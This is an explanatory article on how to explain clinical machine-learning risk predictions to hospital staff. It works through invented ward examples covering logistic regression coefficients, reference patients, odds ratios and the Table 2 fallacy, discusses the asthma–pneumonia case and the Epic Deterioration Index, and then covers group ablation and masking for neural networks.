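# Explaining clinical machine-learning predictions to staff: linear coefficients, group ablation and their limits

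## What it means to say which inputs drive a prediction

A nurse who asks why the hospital's computer system flagged a patient as high risk is asking about a clinical prediction model. This is a formula that uses facts about a patient to calculate the probability that the patient has a condition now or that an event, such as a cardiac arrest or readmission, will happen later. According to the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for these models, they are mainly used to support decisions about whether to order more tests, watch for deterioration or start a treatment.

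Staff have most reason to ask which inputs drive a prediction when it conflicts with their own assessment of the patient. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) presented intensive-care clinicians with such a case, in which an alarm warns of an imminent cardiac arrest that the clinician had not suspected. "Drive" can mean three different things, and an answer that is correct for one meaning may mislead a nurse who had another in mind.

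### An invented ward

Older warning scores are fairly easy to explain. NEWS2, which NHS England uses to monitor adult patients, is based on vital signs that experts chose. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out that it leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results. In a learned model, a computer instead sets the weights from training data, which are the records of past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows.

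Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 past admissions to its general wards, and the patient deteriorated in 600 of them, or 6 per cent. The hospital counts a patient as having deteriorated if, within 48 hours of the prediction, they die, have a cardiac arrest or have an unplanned move to intensive care. The proportion is plausible. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) used records of 63,285 intensive-care admissions, of which 5.4 per cent involved a death or cardiac arrest.

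The hospital makes one prediction per admission, 24 hours after the patient reaches the ward, from 20 features. A feature, which medical statisticians call a predictor, is one input to a model, such as respiratory rate or age. A feature group is a set of features that the analyst treats as one unit. The ward model has four feature groups.

| Feature group | Features |
|---|---|
| Vital signs | respiratory rate, heart rate, systolic blood pressure, temperature, oxygen saturation |
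| Laboratory tests | creatinine, urea, sodium, haemoglobin, white cell count, lactate |
| History | age, chronic lung disease, heart failure, diabetes, number of admissions in the past year |
| Nursing notes | number of notes, number of comments on oxygen readings, any mention of confusion, any mention of concern |

Some models judge how ill a patient is by counting notes and comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes CONCERN, a hospital model whose measurement features record how often nurses take and comment on vital signs, but not the values themselves. The reasoning, explained in the trial protocol *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, is that nurses often notice subtle changes before a patient's physiology worsens, and then watch the patient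 more closely and write more.

The developers train on 7,000 of the admissions, 420 of which involved a deterioration, and set aside the other 3,000 for testing, 180 of which did. They build two versions of the model from the same data, a logistic regression and a neural network.

### From inputs to a risk

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, its coefficient. It multiplies every feature by its coefficient, adds up the products and adds a constant. The total is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the predicted risk. A toy version with two features (the ward model has 20, and its own weights) could look like this:

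log-odds = −7 + 0.2 × respiratory rate + 0.5 × number of comments on oxygen readings

For a patient who takes 18 breaths a minute and has no comments, the log-odds come to −3.4. The model converts log-odds to a risk with 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), which here gives 3 per cent. A patient with 26 breaths a minute and three comments has log-odds of −0.3 and a risk of 43 per cent. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* recommends thinking of 100 people with the same risk factors, and in this case about 43 of them would deteriorate. The percentage is easy to misread as a statement about this one patient.

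The model uses log-odds because a sum of weighted features can be any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. As a result, equal steps in log-odds produce unequal changes in risk. The ward's average risk of 6 per cent corresponds to log-odds of −2.75. Adding 1 raises the risk to 15 per cent, and adding another 1 raises it to 32 per cent.

A neural network puts one or more hidden layers of small calculating units between the features and the risk. Each unit forms its own weighted sum and then applies a non-linear function to it. One common function replaces any negative result with zero. Here is a toy network with a single hidden unit:

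unit = 0.5 × (respiratory rate − 20) + number of comments − 3, or zero if that is negative

log-odds = −3 + unit

The unit stays at zero and the risk at 5 per cent for a patient who breathes 20 times a minute and has three comments, and also for one who breathes 26 times a minute and has none. If a patient has both three comments and a rate of 26, the unit rises to 3, the log-odds to 0 and the risk to 50 per cent. The same three comments add nothing to the risk at a rate of 20 but 45 percentage points at a rate of 26. Real networks contain many such units, often in several layers. Janse, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2025) point out in *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts* that a network with no hidden layer and a single logistic output unit is a logistic regression.

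Training adjusts the weights in both versions to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from what happened. The usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome is the log loss, which is −ln(p) for a patient who deteriorated and −ln(1−p) for one who did not, averaged over all patients, where p is the predicted risk. If a patient with a predicted risk of 43 per cent deteriorates, the loss for that patient is 0.84. If the predicted risk had been 3 per cent, the loss would have been 3.5, because confident mistakes add the most to the average.

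After training, the developers test the model on the 3,000 admissions they set aside. A common measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random one who did not. In the test set, 180 patients deteriorated and 2,820 did not, which makes 507,600 pairs with one patient from each group. An AUROC of 0.80 would mean that the model ranks about 406,000 of those pairs correctly. A model that cannot tell the patients apart scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

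The AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked by predicted risk, so it can be high even when the risks are far off. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, though almost no patient would then appear ill. Calibration, meaning whether a predicted 10 per cent corresponds to 10 patients in 100, has to be checked separately.

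Feature importance is a loose term for any number meant to express how much a feature or group of features matters to a prediction or to a model's accuracy. A global explanation describes the model over all patients, and a local one describes the prediction for one patient. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a critical-care model, for which a global method gives age one fixed score and a local method gives it a separate score for each patient. A nurse at the bedside is asking for a local explanation, while a committee deciding whether the hospital should adopt the model needs a global one. Neither can replace the other. In the toy network, for example, the comments matter over the ward as a whole but not at all for the patient who breathes 20 times a minute.

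### Three questions in one word

Someone who asks what drives a prediction may want to know which features this particular model uses. The model's formula alone determines the answer. If changing a feature while holding the others fixed never changes the output, the model does not use that feature, even if it is medically important.

It may also mean asking what information the records hold about the outcome, which is a question about patients and hospitals rather than the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show that explanations of the model and the data can differ. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. An explanation of the model has to give body mass index a score of zero, while an explanation of the data gives it some credit because it is correlated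 with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues argue that neither is right in general. Someone refused a loan needs to know about the bank's model, whereas a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the data and little about the model.

Patient records reflect staff decisions as well as the patient's physical state. Staff decide which blood tests to order and when, and *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) treats the order and its timing as information about survival, separate from the test result. A feature can therefore carry information because it reflects what staff were already thinking.

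The remaining meaning is causal and concerns what would happen to the patient if somebody changed the input. A prediction model does not need to answer that question. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) write in *Precision psychiatry* that its aim is to predict the outcome from features that may or may not be causes, and they reject as overstated the view that a model without causal content is futile or harmful. Problems arise when someone reads causes into the model. The mathematics does not reveal this mistake, because studies of causes often use logistic regression too. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* distinguishes the two by their aim and choice of variables. A predictive model can include anything that improves the prediction, while a causal study selects its variables to isolate the effect of one exposure.

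Janse and colleagues describe a kidney patient whose predicted risk of kidney failure falls when someone types in a lower albumin-creatinine ratio, a urine measurement. They give three reasons to distrust the new figure. The original prediction was based on past patients with similar values, and the altered patient may no longer resemble them. Lowering the ratio in real life takes time, during which risk continues to build up. And the ratio may not be what causes the kidneys to fail. *From algorithms to action* points out that a predicted risk also assumes clinicians will go on making the same treatment decisions as before.

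The three questions have different answers for the patient with 26 breaths a minute and three comments. Suppose this patient has pneumonia. During the night a nurse turned up the supplemental oxygen three times to hold the saturation at 95 per cent, and each time typed a comment beside the reading. Nurses told Rossetti and colleagues that they typically comment on oxygen readings to let the physician know that the reading looks normal only because the nurse keeps adjusting the oxygen.

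The comments and the fast breathing raised the model's predicted risk, but the saturation reading did not, because 95 per cent looks healthy. The records also contain the oxygen flow rate, a more direct sign of trouble, but the developers never made it a feature. A model that included it might predict almost as well without the comments. The pneumonia is making the patient worse. Deleting the comments would lower the predicted risk but leave the patient just as ill, and turning down the oxygen because high flow is associated with deterioration would be dangerous.

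A nurse who hears "the comments drove this prediction" can easily take it as a statement about the illness. Haufe and colleagues observe that most existing methods try to identify the features a model uses, without establishing what role those features play in the process that produced the data. Coefficients and ablation results are also computed from the model, so any conclusions drawn from them about the records or about causes need further evidence.

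### Why the two models get different explanations

Developers usually explain a linear model by its coefficients because the coefficients fully describe what the model does. Each feature has one weight, the same for every patient, and the log-odds are the weighted sum of the features. A neural network has weights too, but a feature's influence runs through many units and depends on the other features, as the comments' influence did in the toy network. *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* (Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar) notes that one can write out a network's whole computation without making it interpretable. Developers therefore often use group ablation, removing a feature group's information and measuring how much the prediction or the accuracy changes.

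In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a 1990s project that built models to predict death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The logistic regression gave asthma a negative weight, as if it protected patients, because patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, where treatment kept more of them alive. The developers could see and correct that weight. They assumed that the more accurate neural network had picked up the same pattern, and they decided against using it because they could not tell what else in it needed fixing.

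Interpreting a weight takes knowledge from outside the model, even when the weight is visible. The developers recognised the asthma weight as wrong because they knew how hospitals treat asthma, which they could not have learned from the formula. Haufe and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can interpret even a simple linear model unambiguously without knowing how its inputs relate to one another and to the outcome.

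## Reading the coefficients of a linear model

A logistic regression adds up its features before it converts the total into a risk, so an analyst can split any patient's log-odds into one part per feature with nothing left over. The split needs a starting point. Analysts use a reference patient, real or imaginary, and state that patient's value for every feature. The formula is then

log-odds = a + b₁(x₁ − r₁) + b₂(x₂ − r₂) + … + bₙ(xₙ − rₙ)

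where x₁ is the patient's value for the first feature, r₁ is the reference patient's value and b₁ is the coefficient. Each product is the contribution of one feature. The intercept, a, is what remains when every contribution is zero, so it is the log-odds of the reference patient.

### One patient, step by step

Another invented model uses only respiratory rate, age and whether the patient is on oxygen therapy. The analyst chooses a reference patient who is 65, takes 16 breaths a minute and is not on oxygen. The intercept is −3.5, which gives the reference patient a risk of 2.9 per cent. The nurse is asking about a patient who is 80, takes 26 breaths a minute and is on oxygen.

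| Feature | Patient | Reference | Difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 26 | 16 | 10 | 0.1 per breath | 1.0 |
| Age | 80 | 65 | 15 | 0.03 per year | 0.45 |
| Oxygen therapy | yes (1) | no (0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The contributions add up to 2.25. Adding that to the intercept gives log-odds of −1.25, which corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e^1.25), or 22 per cent.

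Expressing contributions as shares of the rise in log-odds works only when they all have the same sign. Here they do, and fast breathing accounts for 44 per cent of the rise, oxygen for 36 per cent and age for 20 per cent. If the patient were 50, age would contribute −0.45 and the total would be 1.35. Breathing would then account for 74 per cent of the rise and age for minus 33 per cent, which means nothing to most people. Listing the contributions with plus and minus signs avoids this problem.

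Percentage points of risk are more familiar than log-odds, but contributions that add up in log-odds don't add up in points, because the effect of each one on risk depends on the patient's other features. In a patient who differs from the reference only in breathing fast, the contribution of 1.0 raises the log-odds from −3.5 to −2.5 and the risk from 2.9 to 7.6 per cent, or about 5 points. In a patient who is also 80 and on oxygen, the same 1.0 raises the log-odds from −2.25 to −1.25 and the risk from 9.5 to 22 per cent, or about 13 points.

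The actual patient and the reference patient differ by 19 points. Adding each of the three features to the reference patient on its own gives effects that total less than 10 points, while removing each from the actual patient on its own gives a total of about 30. Neither total is wrong, but a display that mixes them will confuse people.

Medical papers usually report an odds ratio instead of a coefficient. The odds are p/(1−p), the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio is e raised to the power of the coefficient or contribution. A contribution of 1.0 therefore multiplies the odds by 2.7, but it multiplies the risk by less. In the two cases above, the risk rose by factors of 2.6 and 2.3. For a patient who started at 50 per cent, it would rise to 73 per cent, a factor of 1.5, whereas multiplying it by 2.7 would give more than 100 per cent. Odds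 ratios are close to risk ratios only when the risk stays low throughout.

When the outcome is common, an odds ratio can differ greatly from the ratio of the risks. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (Carlin and Moreno-Betancur, 2023) reprints results from a study of 282 cases of a bowel blockage in young children, which doctors treated by pumping air into the bowel. For a well-hydrated child with recent symptoms and no other warning signs, the odds of success were 10.1, or a 91 per cent chance. Dehydration of 6 to 10 per cent had an odds ratio of 0.10, which reduces that chance to 50 per cent, not to a tenth of its value. Readers can work this out because a note under the table gives the baseline odds. Odds ratios cannot be converted into risks without a baseline or an intercept.

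### What the choice of reference does

The top factor for a patient can change with the reference patient, even though the prediction does not. Here the same 80-year-old, with the same coefficients and 22 per cent risk, is compared with three reference patients who are not on oxygen.

| Reference patient | Risk of the reference patient | Respiratory rate | Age | Oxygen therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
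| Aged 65, 16 breaths a minute | 2.9% | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Aged 30, 16 breaths a minute | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Aged 65, 24 breaths a minute | 6.3% | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.8 |

The factor at the top of the list depends on which patient this one is compared with. It is breathing rate when the comparison is an ordinary 65-year-old, age when it is a healthy 30-year-old, and oxygen when it is a 65-year-old who already breathes fast, as many patients on a respiratory ward do. Each list gives the correct reasons that this patient's risk is higher than the comparison patient's, but a nurse can't interpret the list without knowing who the comparison patient is.

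If an analyst states no reference and multiplies each coefficient by the patient's raw value, the implied reference is a patient whose age and breathing rate are both zero. Breathing then contributes 2.6, age 2.4 and oxygen 0.8, and age looks almost as important as breathing for every elderly patient on the ward.

A common choice of reference is the average patient in the training data. This suits measurements such as respiratory rate but has an odd effect on yes-or-no features. If 30 per cent of the training patients were on oxygen, the reference value is 0.3. With a coefficient of 0.8, a patient on oxygen gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and a patient who isn't gets −0.24, so the display shows most of the ward a small reduction in risk for not being on oxygen. If the hospital recalculates its averages every month, a patient's list can also change while the patient and the model stay the same. It is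 better to fix the reference and print it beside the list.

### Ranking features that have different units

The coefficients in the example are 0.1 for respiratory rate, 0.03 for age and 0.8 for oxygen, but they don't show that oxygen matters most and age least. The coefficient for age is small because age is measured in years. In decades it would be 0.3, three times the coefficient for respiratory rate, and every prediction would be the same. The problem is worse for laboratory tests, because countries report them in different units. A creatinine coefficient of 0.005 per micromole per litre becomes 0.44 per milligram per decilitre.

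The usual remedy is to standardise each coefficient by multiplying it by the standard deviation of its feature, a measure of how widely the values spread around their average. The result is the change in log-odds for a typical-sized difference between patients. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 breaths for respiratory rate, 18 years for age and 0.46 for oxygen, a yes-or-no feature that applies to 30 per cent of patients. The standardised coefficients are then 0.40 for respiratory rate, 0.54 for age and 0.37 for oxygen, which puts age first.

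*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of an In-Hospital Optimized Early Warning Score* (O'Brien, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) includes a chart of this kind for a deterioration model built from 87,897 admissions to Duke University Hospital. Systolic blood pressure, pulse, supplemental oxygen, type of admission and respiratory rate were among the strongest features. Most of the strongest features are also in NEWS, the simpler score the hospital already used.

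Standardising has drawbacks. The coefficients lose their original units, so a nurse can no longer multiply one by a patient's respiratory rate. They also depend on which patients are in the data. If the hospital ran the example model only on a geriatric ward, where the standard deviation of age might be 6 years, the standardised coefficient for age would fall from 0.54 to 0.18 and age would drop to last place, although the model had not changed. For a condition that only 2 per cent of patients have, a raw coefficient of 0.8 becomes 0.11 when standardised, although the model still adds the full 0.8 for each patient who has it.

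A standardised coefficient is also a global explanation. A feature that ranks near the top globally may contribute nothing to an individual patient's prediction if that patient's value equals the reference.

### Penalties, curves and interactions

Developers often add a penalty to the loss during training to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data. In ridge regression, the penalty is a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients, and in the lasso it is a multiple of the sum of their absolute values. Both pull the coefficients towards zero, and the lasso sets some of them to exactly zero.

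In a linear regression with standardised, uncorrelated features, ridge multiplies every coefficient by the same fraction, while the lasso moves each one toward zero by the same amount and stops at zero. For example, coefficients of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 might become 0.4, 0.32 and 0.08 with ridge, and 0.35, 0.25 and 0 with the lasso.

Contributions can still be calculated the same way, because the model uses the shrunken coefficients to make its predictions. But these coefficients no longer fairly measure how strongly each feature is associated with the outcome in the records, because the penalty deliberately makes them too small. The model ignores a feature whose coefficient is zero, but that feature may still be informative. When two features carry much the same information, the lasso may keep either one. The penalty acts on the size of a coefficient, which depends on the feature's unit, so developers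 usually standardise the features before training. Anyone who uses the coefficients afterwards has to check which scale they are on.

Curved effects are common in medicine because many measurements are dangerous at both ends. O'Brien and colleagues allowed for this at Duke by giving the model both the value and the square of vital signs such as heart rate. An invented version for heart rate, with 80 beats a minute as the reference, might be

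contribution = 0.01 × (heart rate − 80) + 0.0005 × (heart rate − 80)²

Heart rates of 40 and 100 both contribute 0.4. Someone who read only the linear coefficient of 0.01 would conclude that a faster heart always means more risk, so a display has to show the linear and squared terms as one contribution. The effect of an extra beat also depends on the starting rate, since going from 80 to 100 adds 0.4 and going from 100 to 120 adds 0.8.

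A linear model can also represent a curved relationship between a measurement and risk if the measurement is divided into categories. The Duke model sorts each laboratory test into "not ordered", "normal", "high" and "low". One category is the reference, and the coefficients of the others are differences from it. If the reference is "not ordered", a normal result can get a positive coefficient, because doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. A display showing "normal sodium: raises risk" would describe such a model accurately but would baffle staff.

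An interaction is a term that multiplies two features, used when one changes the effect of the other. Suppose the developers of the three-feature model add 0.05 × (respiratory rate − 16) × oxygen therapy. Each extra breath per minute then adds 0.1 to the log-odds for a patient without oxygen and 0.15 for a patient with it. For the 80-year-old, the new term adds 0.5 to the log-odds. That 0.5 depends on both features, so it needs its own line, such as "fast breathing despite oxygen".

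With an interaction in the model, the reference affects the coefficients as well as the contributions. The oxygen coefficient of 0.8 is now the effect of oxygen on the prediction at 16 breaths a minute. If the analyst moves the reference to 24 breaths, the coefficient becomes 1.2, although the model is unchanged. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, advise centring each feature in an interaction on a value that is common among the patients, because a coefficient that describes people aged zero is not useful. They also concede that flexible curves and many interactions can make a model more accurate but its coefficients uninterpretable. They suggest comparing the model's output for specific values, such as a smoker of one pack a day and a non-smoker. They worry that the extra work leads some researchers to settle for a worse model.

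### The Table 2 fallacy

In the three-feature model, the coefficient of 0.03 for age means that if two patients have the same respiratory rate and oxygen status but one is a year older, the model gives the older patient log-odds 0.03 higher. The coefficient describes a difference between patients, not the effect of changing something about one patient. People rarely confuse the two for oxygen therapy, where the coefficient is positive because staff give oxygen to patients who are already in trouble, but they often do for less familiar features.

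Readers commit the Table 2 fallacy when they assume that every coefficient in a regression is the same kind of effect. The name comes from medical papers, which tend to describe their patients in Table 1 and list all the coefficients in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland show why this assumption fails even when the model is correct. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke over ten years, using a model that contains HIV, smoking and age. They assume that age affects smoking, HIV and stroke, that smoking affects HIV and stroke, and that HIV affects stroke.

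The coefficient for HIV then measures its total effect on the log-odds of stroke. The coefficient for smoking measures only a direct effect, because the model holds HIV fixed and so leaves out any harm that smoking does by making HIV infection more likely. The coefficient for age leaves out everything that age does through smoking or HIV, so the three coefficients measure different kinds of effect even though they look alike in the table.

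The coefficients are harder to interpret if something the researchers didn't measure, such as poverty, affects both smoking and stroke. The coefficient for HIV is still sound, but the one for smoking now mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of poverty. The coefficient for age is also biased, though less obviously, because age and poverty both influence how much people smoke. Among people who smoke the same amount, age and poverty are therefore correlated, and the age coefficient includes some of the effect of poverty.

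The same thing happens to age in the ward example. Suppose patients who are 15 years older also breathe, on average, two breaths a minute faster and are 10 percentage points more likely to be on oxygen. Their log-odds are then higher on average by 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.73. A list of contributions puts 0.45 under age and the rest under breathing and oxygen. A geriatrician who objects that the model underrates age may be thinking of the 0.73.

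DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial for users of causal diagrams, notes that a direct effect can be weaker or stronger than the total effect, or have the opposite sign. It concludes that usually at most one coefficient in a model is a total causal effect. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur similarly write that the coefficients do not estimate the causal effects of every variable at once under any reasonable assumptions. According to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, this is because a single model adjusts every variable for the same set of other variables, while each causal question needs its own set.

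These arguments concern studies whose researchers chose the variables with at least one causal question in mind. The developers of a deterioration model have no causal question, so there is no reason to expect even one of its coefficients to be a causal effect.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Reading a coefficient as causal could do harm, as the pneumonia models that gave asthma a negative weight show. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the project behind them, in which the researchers built eight models from 9,847 patient cases and tested them on another 4,352.

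Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, describes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, how they found the asthma pattern. One of their models was a set of rules that people could read, though it was less accurate than the neural network. It produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers showed the rule to the project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern in the data was probably real.

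Patients with asthma got intensive treatment and, according to Caruana (2017) in *Transparent ML*, also tended to seek care sooner. The weight on asthma therefore combined the harm done by the disease with the larger benefit of the care it prompted.

This error differs from the one in the HIV example, and better adjustment for confounding would not necessarily remove it. Under the hospitals' usual practice, patients with asthma may really have died less often from pneumonia because of the care they received. Someone deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know how dangerous asthma is without that care, and the records held little information about that. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes a later model of the same problem in which a history of heart disease, a history of chest pain and an obstructed airway also lowered the predicted risk.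 Caruana calls this model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care.

For a patient with asthma, a list of contributions would have correctly shown that asthma lowered the model's estimate, but that alone would not have protected anyone. Repairing the model by hand can also take more than changing one number, since related features may carry part of the same pattern. Still, the researchers accepted a lower AUROC so that they could see the weight. Verma and Gill (2021), in lecture slides on the paper by Caruana and colleagues, give the AUROC as 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for the logistic regression.

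### The Epic Deterioration Index

Many nurses and doctors in the United States already see explanations of a regression model in their work. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its Deterioration Index in 2017, and hundreds of hospitals have adopted it. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) describes the index as an ordinal logistic regression, a version of logistic regression for ordered outcomes. Here the outcomes, in order of severity, are no event, an escalation of care such as a move to intensive care, and death. This kind of model usually has one set of coefficients and a separate intercept for each step up in severity. The index scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

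Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023) reports that the tool shows users how much each measure contributed to the prediction, relative to the others. Staff valued this because it helped doctors and nurses agree on a patient's risk. Houston Methodist's tip sheet for doctors, *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021), describes a report in the patient's chart that shows the score and contributing factors.

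Neither document explains how the software calculates those factors. *Predictive DSI* (2025), Epic's summary of how it manages the risks of its predictive tools, mentions visual aids and documentation in the software that help users understand the factors a model considers, but gives no formula. In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) wrote that Epic had not made the model's parameters public. The inputs they list include age, vital signs, laboratory results, and nursing assessments such as the level of consciousness. The number of inputs is also unclear to outsiders, since Stanford Medicine counts 31 and Houston Methodist 16.

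An outsider still can't tell which reference patient the software uses, how it treats a missing blood test, whether it combines curved terms into one factor, or whether the contributions are in log-odds, points of the score or shares of a total. The meaning of a list of factors depends on these details. Hospitals that use the software may find them in the documentation inside it. Until they do, a nurse who sees respiratory rate at the top of the list knows that it matters to the score in some way, but not what it is being compared with.

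The score is also easy to misread, because a number from 0 to 100 looks like a percentage. Singh and colleagues and Byrd and colleagues both found that reading it as one overstates the risk. In Byrd and colleagues' study, patients deteriorated within 12 hours after only 10 per cent of scores of 68.3 or higher. In Singh and colleagues' study of patients with COVID-19, 74 per cent of those who reached 68.8 deteriorated at some point in their stay. The second figure is higher because the patients were sicker, the time window was longer and the study counted patients instead of scores.

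Results for accuracy vary for similar reasons. Byrd and colleagues ran the index at eight hospitals in the American Midwest without showing staff the scores. The AUROC was 0.759 when they counted every score and checked whether the patient deteriorated in the next 12 hours, but 0.685 when they took only the highest score of each stay and checked for deterioration at any time afterwards. Epic's published average fell from 0.801 to 0.710 when it changed its method of evaluation in 2022. Stanford Medicine wanted at least six hours' warning and measured an AUROC of 0.71. At the threshold Stanford chose, one in five alerts was correct and the index missed four out of five patients who deteriorated.

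In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled seven studies with 542,983 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 they calculated from Epic's figures. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The pool does not include Byrd's eight hospitals, which would probably have lowered the average a little.

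The Epic index performed worse than NEWS, a score that needs no computer, in a comparison of six scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.808 for the Epic index, 0.829 for NEWS and 0.895 for a machine-learning model called eCART. The author affiliations include AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, which is a reason for caution about eCART's result but hardly affects the comparison between Epic and NEWS. NEWS gives a patient points for each vital sign outside its normal range and adds them up. Each vital sign's points are its contribution to the score, measured against a published normal range, so a nurse can check them by hand.

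## Removing groups of inputs from a neural model

A neural network has no single weight for respiratory rate, so a nurse has no equivalent of the NEWS points to check. If the ward's network has 32 units in its first hidden layer, each feature has 32 weights in that layer alone, some positive and some negative.

With only one hidden layer, an analyst can still work out how fast the log-odds rise as one feature rises. When the units replace negative results with zero, the formula is

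slope for a feature = sum of (weight from the feature to a unit × weight from that unit to the log-odds)

where the sum covers only the units that are above zero for this patient. Different patients have different units above zero, so they have different slopes. The toy network on the ward had one unit, 0.5 × (respiratory rate − 20) + number of comments − 3. The slope for comments is 1 for a patient with 26 breaths a minute and three comments, and 0 for a patient with 20 breaths and two comments.

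Networks that read a record over time mix the features further. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for a recurrent network, which calculates its internal state at each time step from the new readings and its previous state. Monday's blood pressure therefore passes through the same weights again on Tuesday and Wednesday, each time combined with newer readings.

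Group ablation avoids the weights altogether, so it works for any model that turns features into a risk.

### Choosing the groups

Removing features one at a time is slow and often misleading. *Consensus of state of the art mortality prediction models* (Jones, Deligianni and colleagues, 2023) used 629 features from the health records of people in and around Glasgow. Retraining a network ten times without each feature would take 6,290 training runs, while doing the same for six groups of features would take 60. When several features carry similar information, the network can also use the remaining ones in place of the one removed, so removing any one of them may change little.

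Some features make sense only as a group. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, give the example of a categorical variable that developers have split into several yes-or-no features. If each hospital department has its own feature, removing the one for cardiology leaves the cardiology patients in no department.

Scoring each feature separately and then combining the scores is not a reliable way to measure a group's importance. In *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023) describe the problems researchers had when they did this for random forests, which are models made of many decision trees. Summing the scores favours large groups, averaging them hides a group in which only a few features matter, and taking the maximum lets one feature set the score for the whole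 group.

Analysts can define groups such as "all laboratory tests" from clinical knowledge, or let an algorithm cluster features that vary together. Groups based on clinical knowledge are usually better for explaining predictions to staff, who would not recognise a cluster of age, urea and two drugs as a category.

The analyst should write the groups down before seeing any results, because otherwise they could try several groupings and pick the one with the most striking result. For example, the number of comments on oxygen readings could belong to nursing notes or to vital signs. Moving it from one group to the other changes the measured importance of both, although the model stays the same.

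Features calculated from the same source usually belong in the same group too. Viswanath, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep and temperature data from wearable devices support noninvasive detection of diabetes*, divided 36 nightly measurements from a ring into five sets, two of which came from its temperature sensor. Removing only one of the two leaves much of the sensor's information in the other, so the researchers removed both to find out how a device without the sensor would perform.

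### Choosing the measure

The analyst also has to decide in advance what counts as a change. The log loss changes with any change in the predicted risks, while the AUROC changes only if the patients' ranking by predicted risk does.

Suppose that removing a group of inputs lowers every patient's log-odds by 1. A predicted risk of 43 per cent becomes 22 per cent, but the AUROC stays the same. Judged by the AUROC alone, the group would seem worthless, although removing it would prevent many alarms that depend on a fixed threshold. A calibration check would detect the change, because the average predicted risk would fall well below the 6 per cent of patients who deteriorate.

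It is sensible to report the loss, the AUROC and the average predicted risk before and after ablation. If the report has room for only one number, the AUROC suits a hospital that uses the model to rank patients for review, and the loss suits one that displays the predictions as percentages.

### Masking

To mask a group, the analyst replaces its values with fixed ones and runs the trained model again on the test patients. Let f(G, R) be the predicted risk for a patient whose values are G in the group and R in the remaining features. The importance of the group is then

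mean loss of f(m, R) − mean loss of f(G, R)

where m stands for the replacement values. For the AUROC, the analyst subtracts the masked result from the full one, so that a positive number still means that the group helps.

If masking the nursing notes lowers the predicted risk for a patient who deteriorated from 43 to 16 per cent, the loss for that patient rises from 0.84 to 1.83. If it lowers the risk for a patient who stayed well from 10 to 8 per cent, the loss falls from 0.11 to 0.08. Masking improves some predictions and worsens others, and the importance of the notes is the average change in loss over all 3,000 test patients.

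Masking measures how much the trained model relies on a group. It is quick because it requires no retraining, but the result depends on the replacement values. Zhao and colleagues note that a related method usually uses zeros or averages as its baseline. Zero is a poor choice for raw measurements such as blood pressure, which is never zero in a living patient. If the developers have standardised the features, zero is the average.

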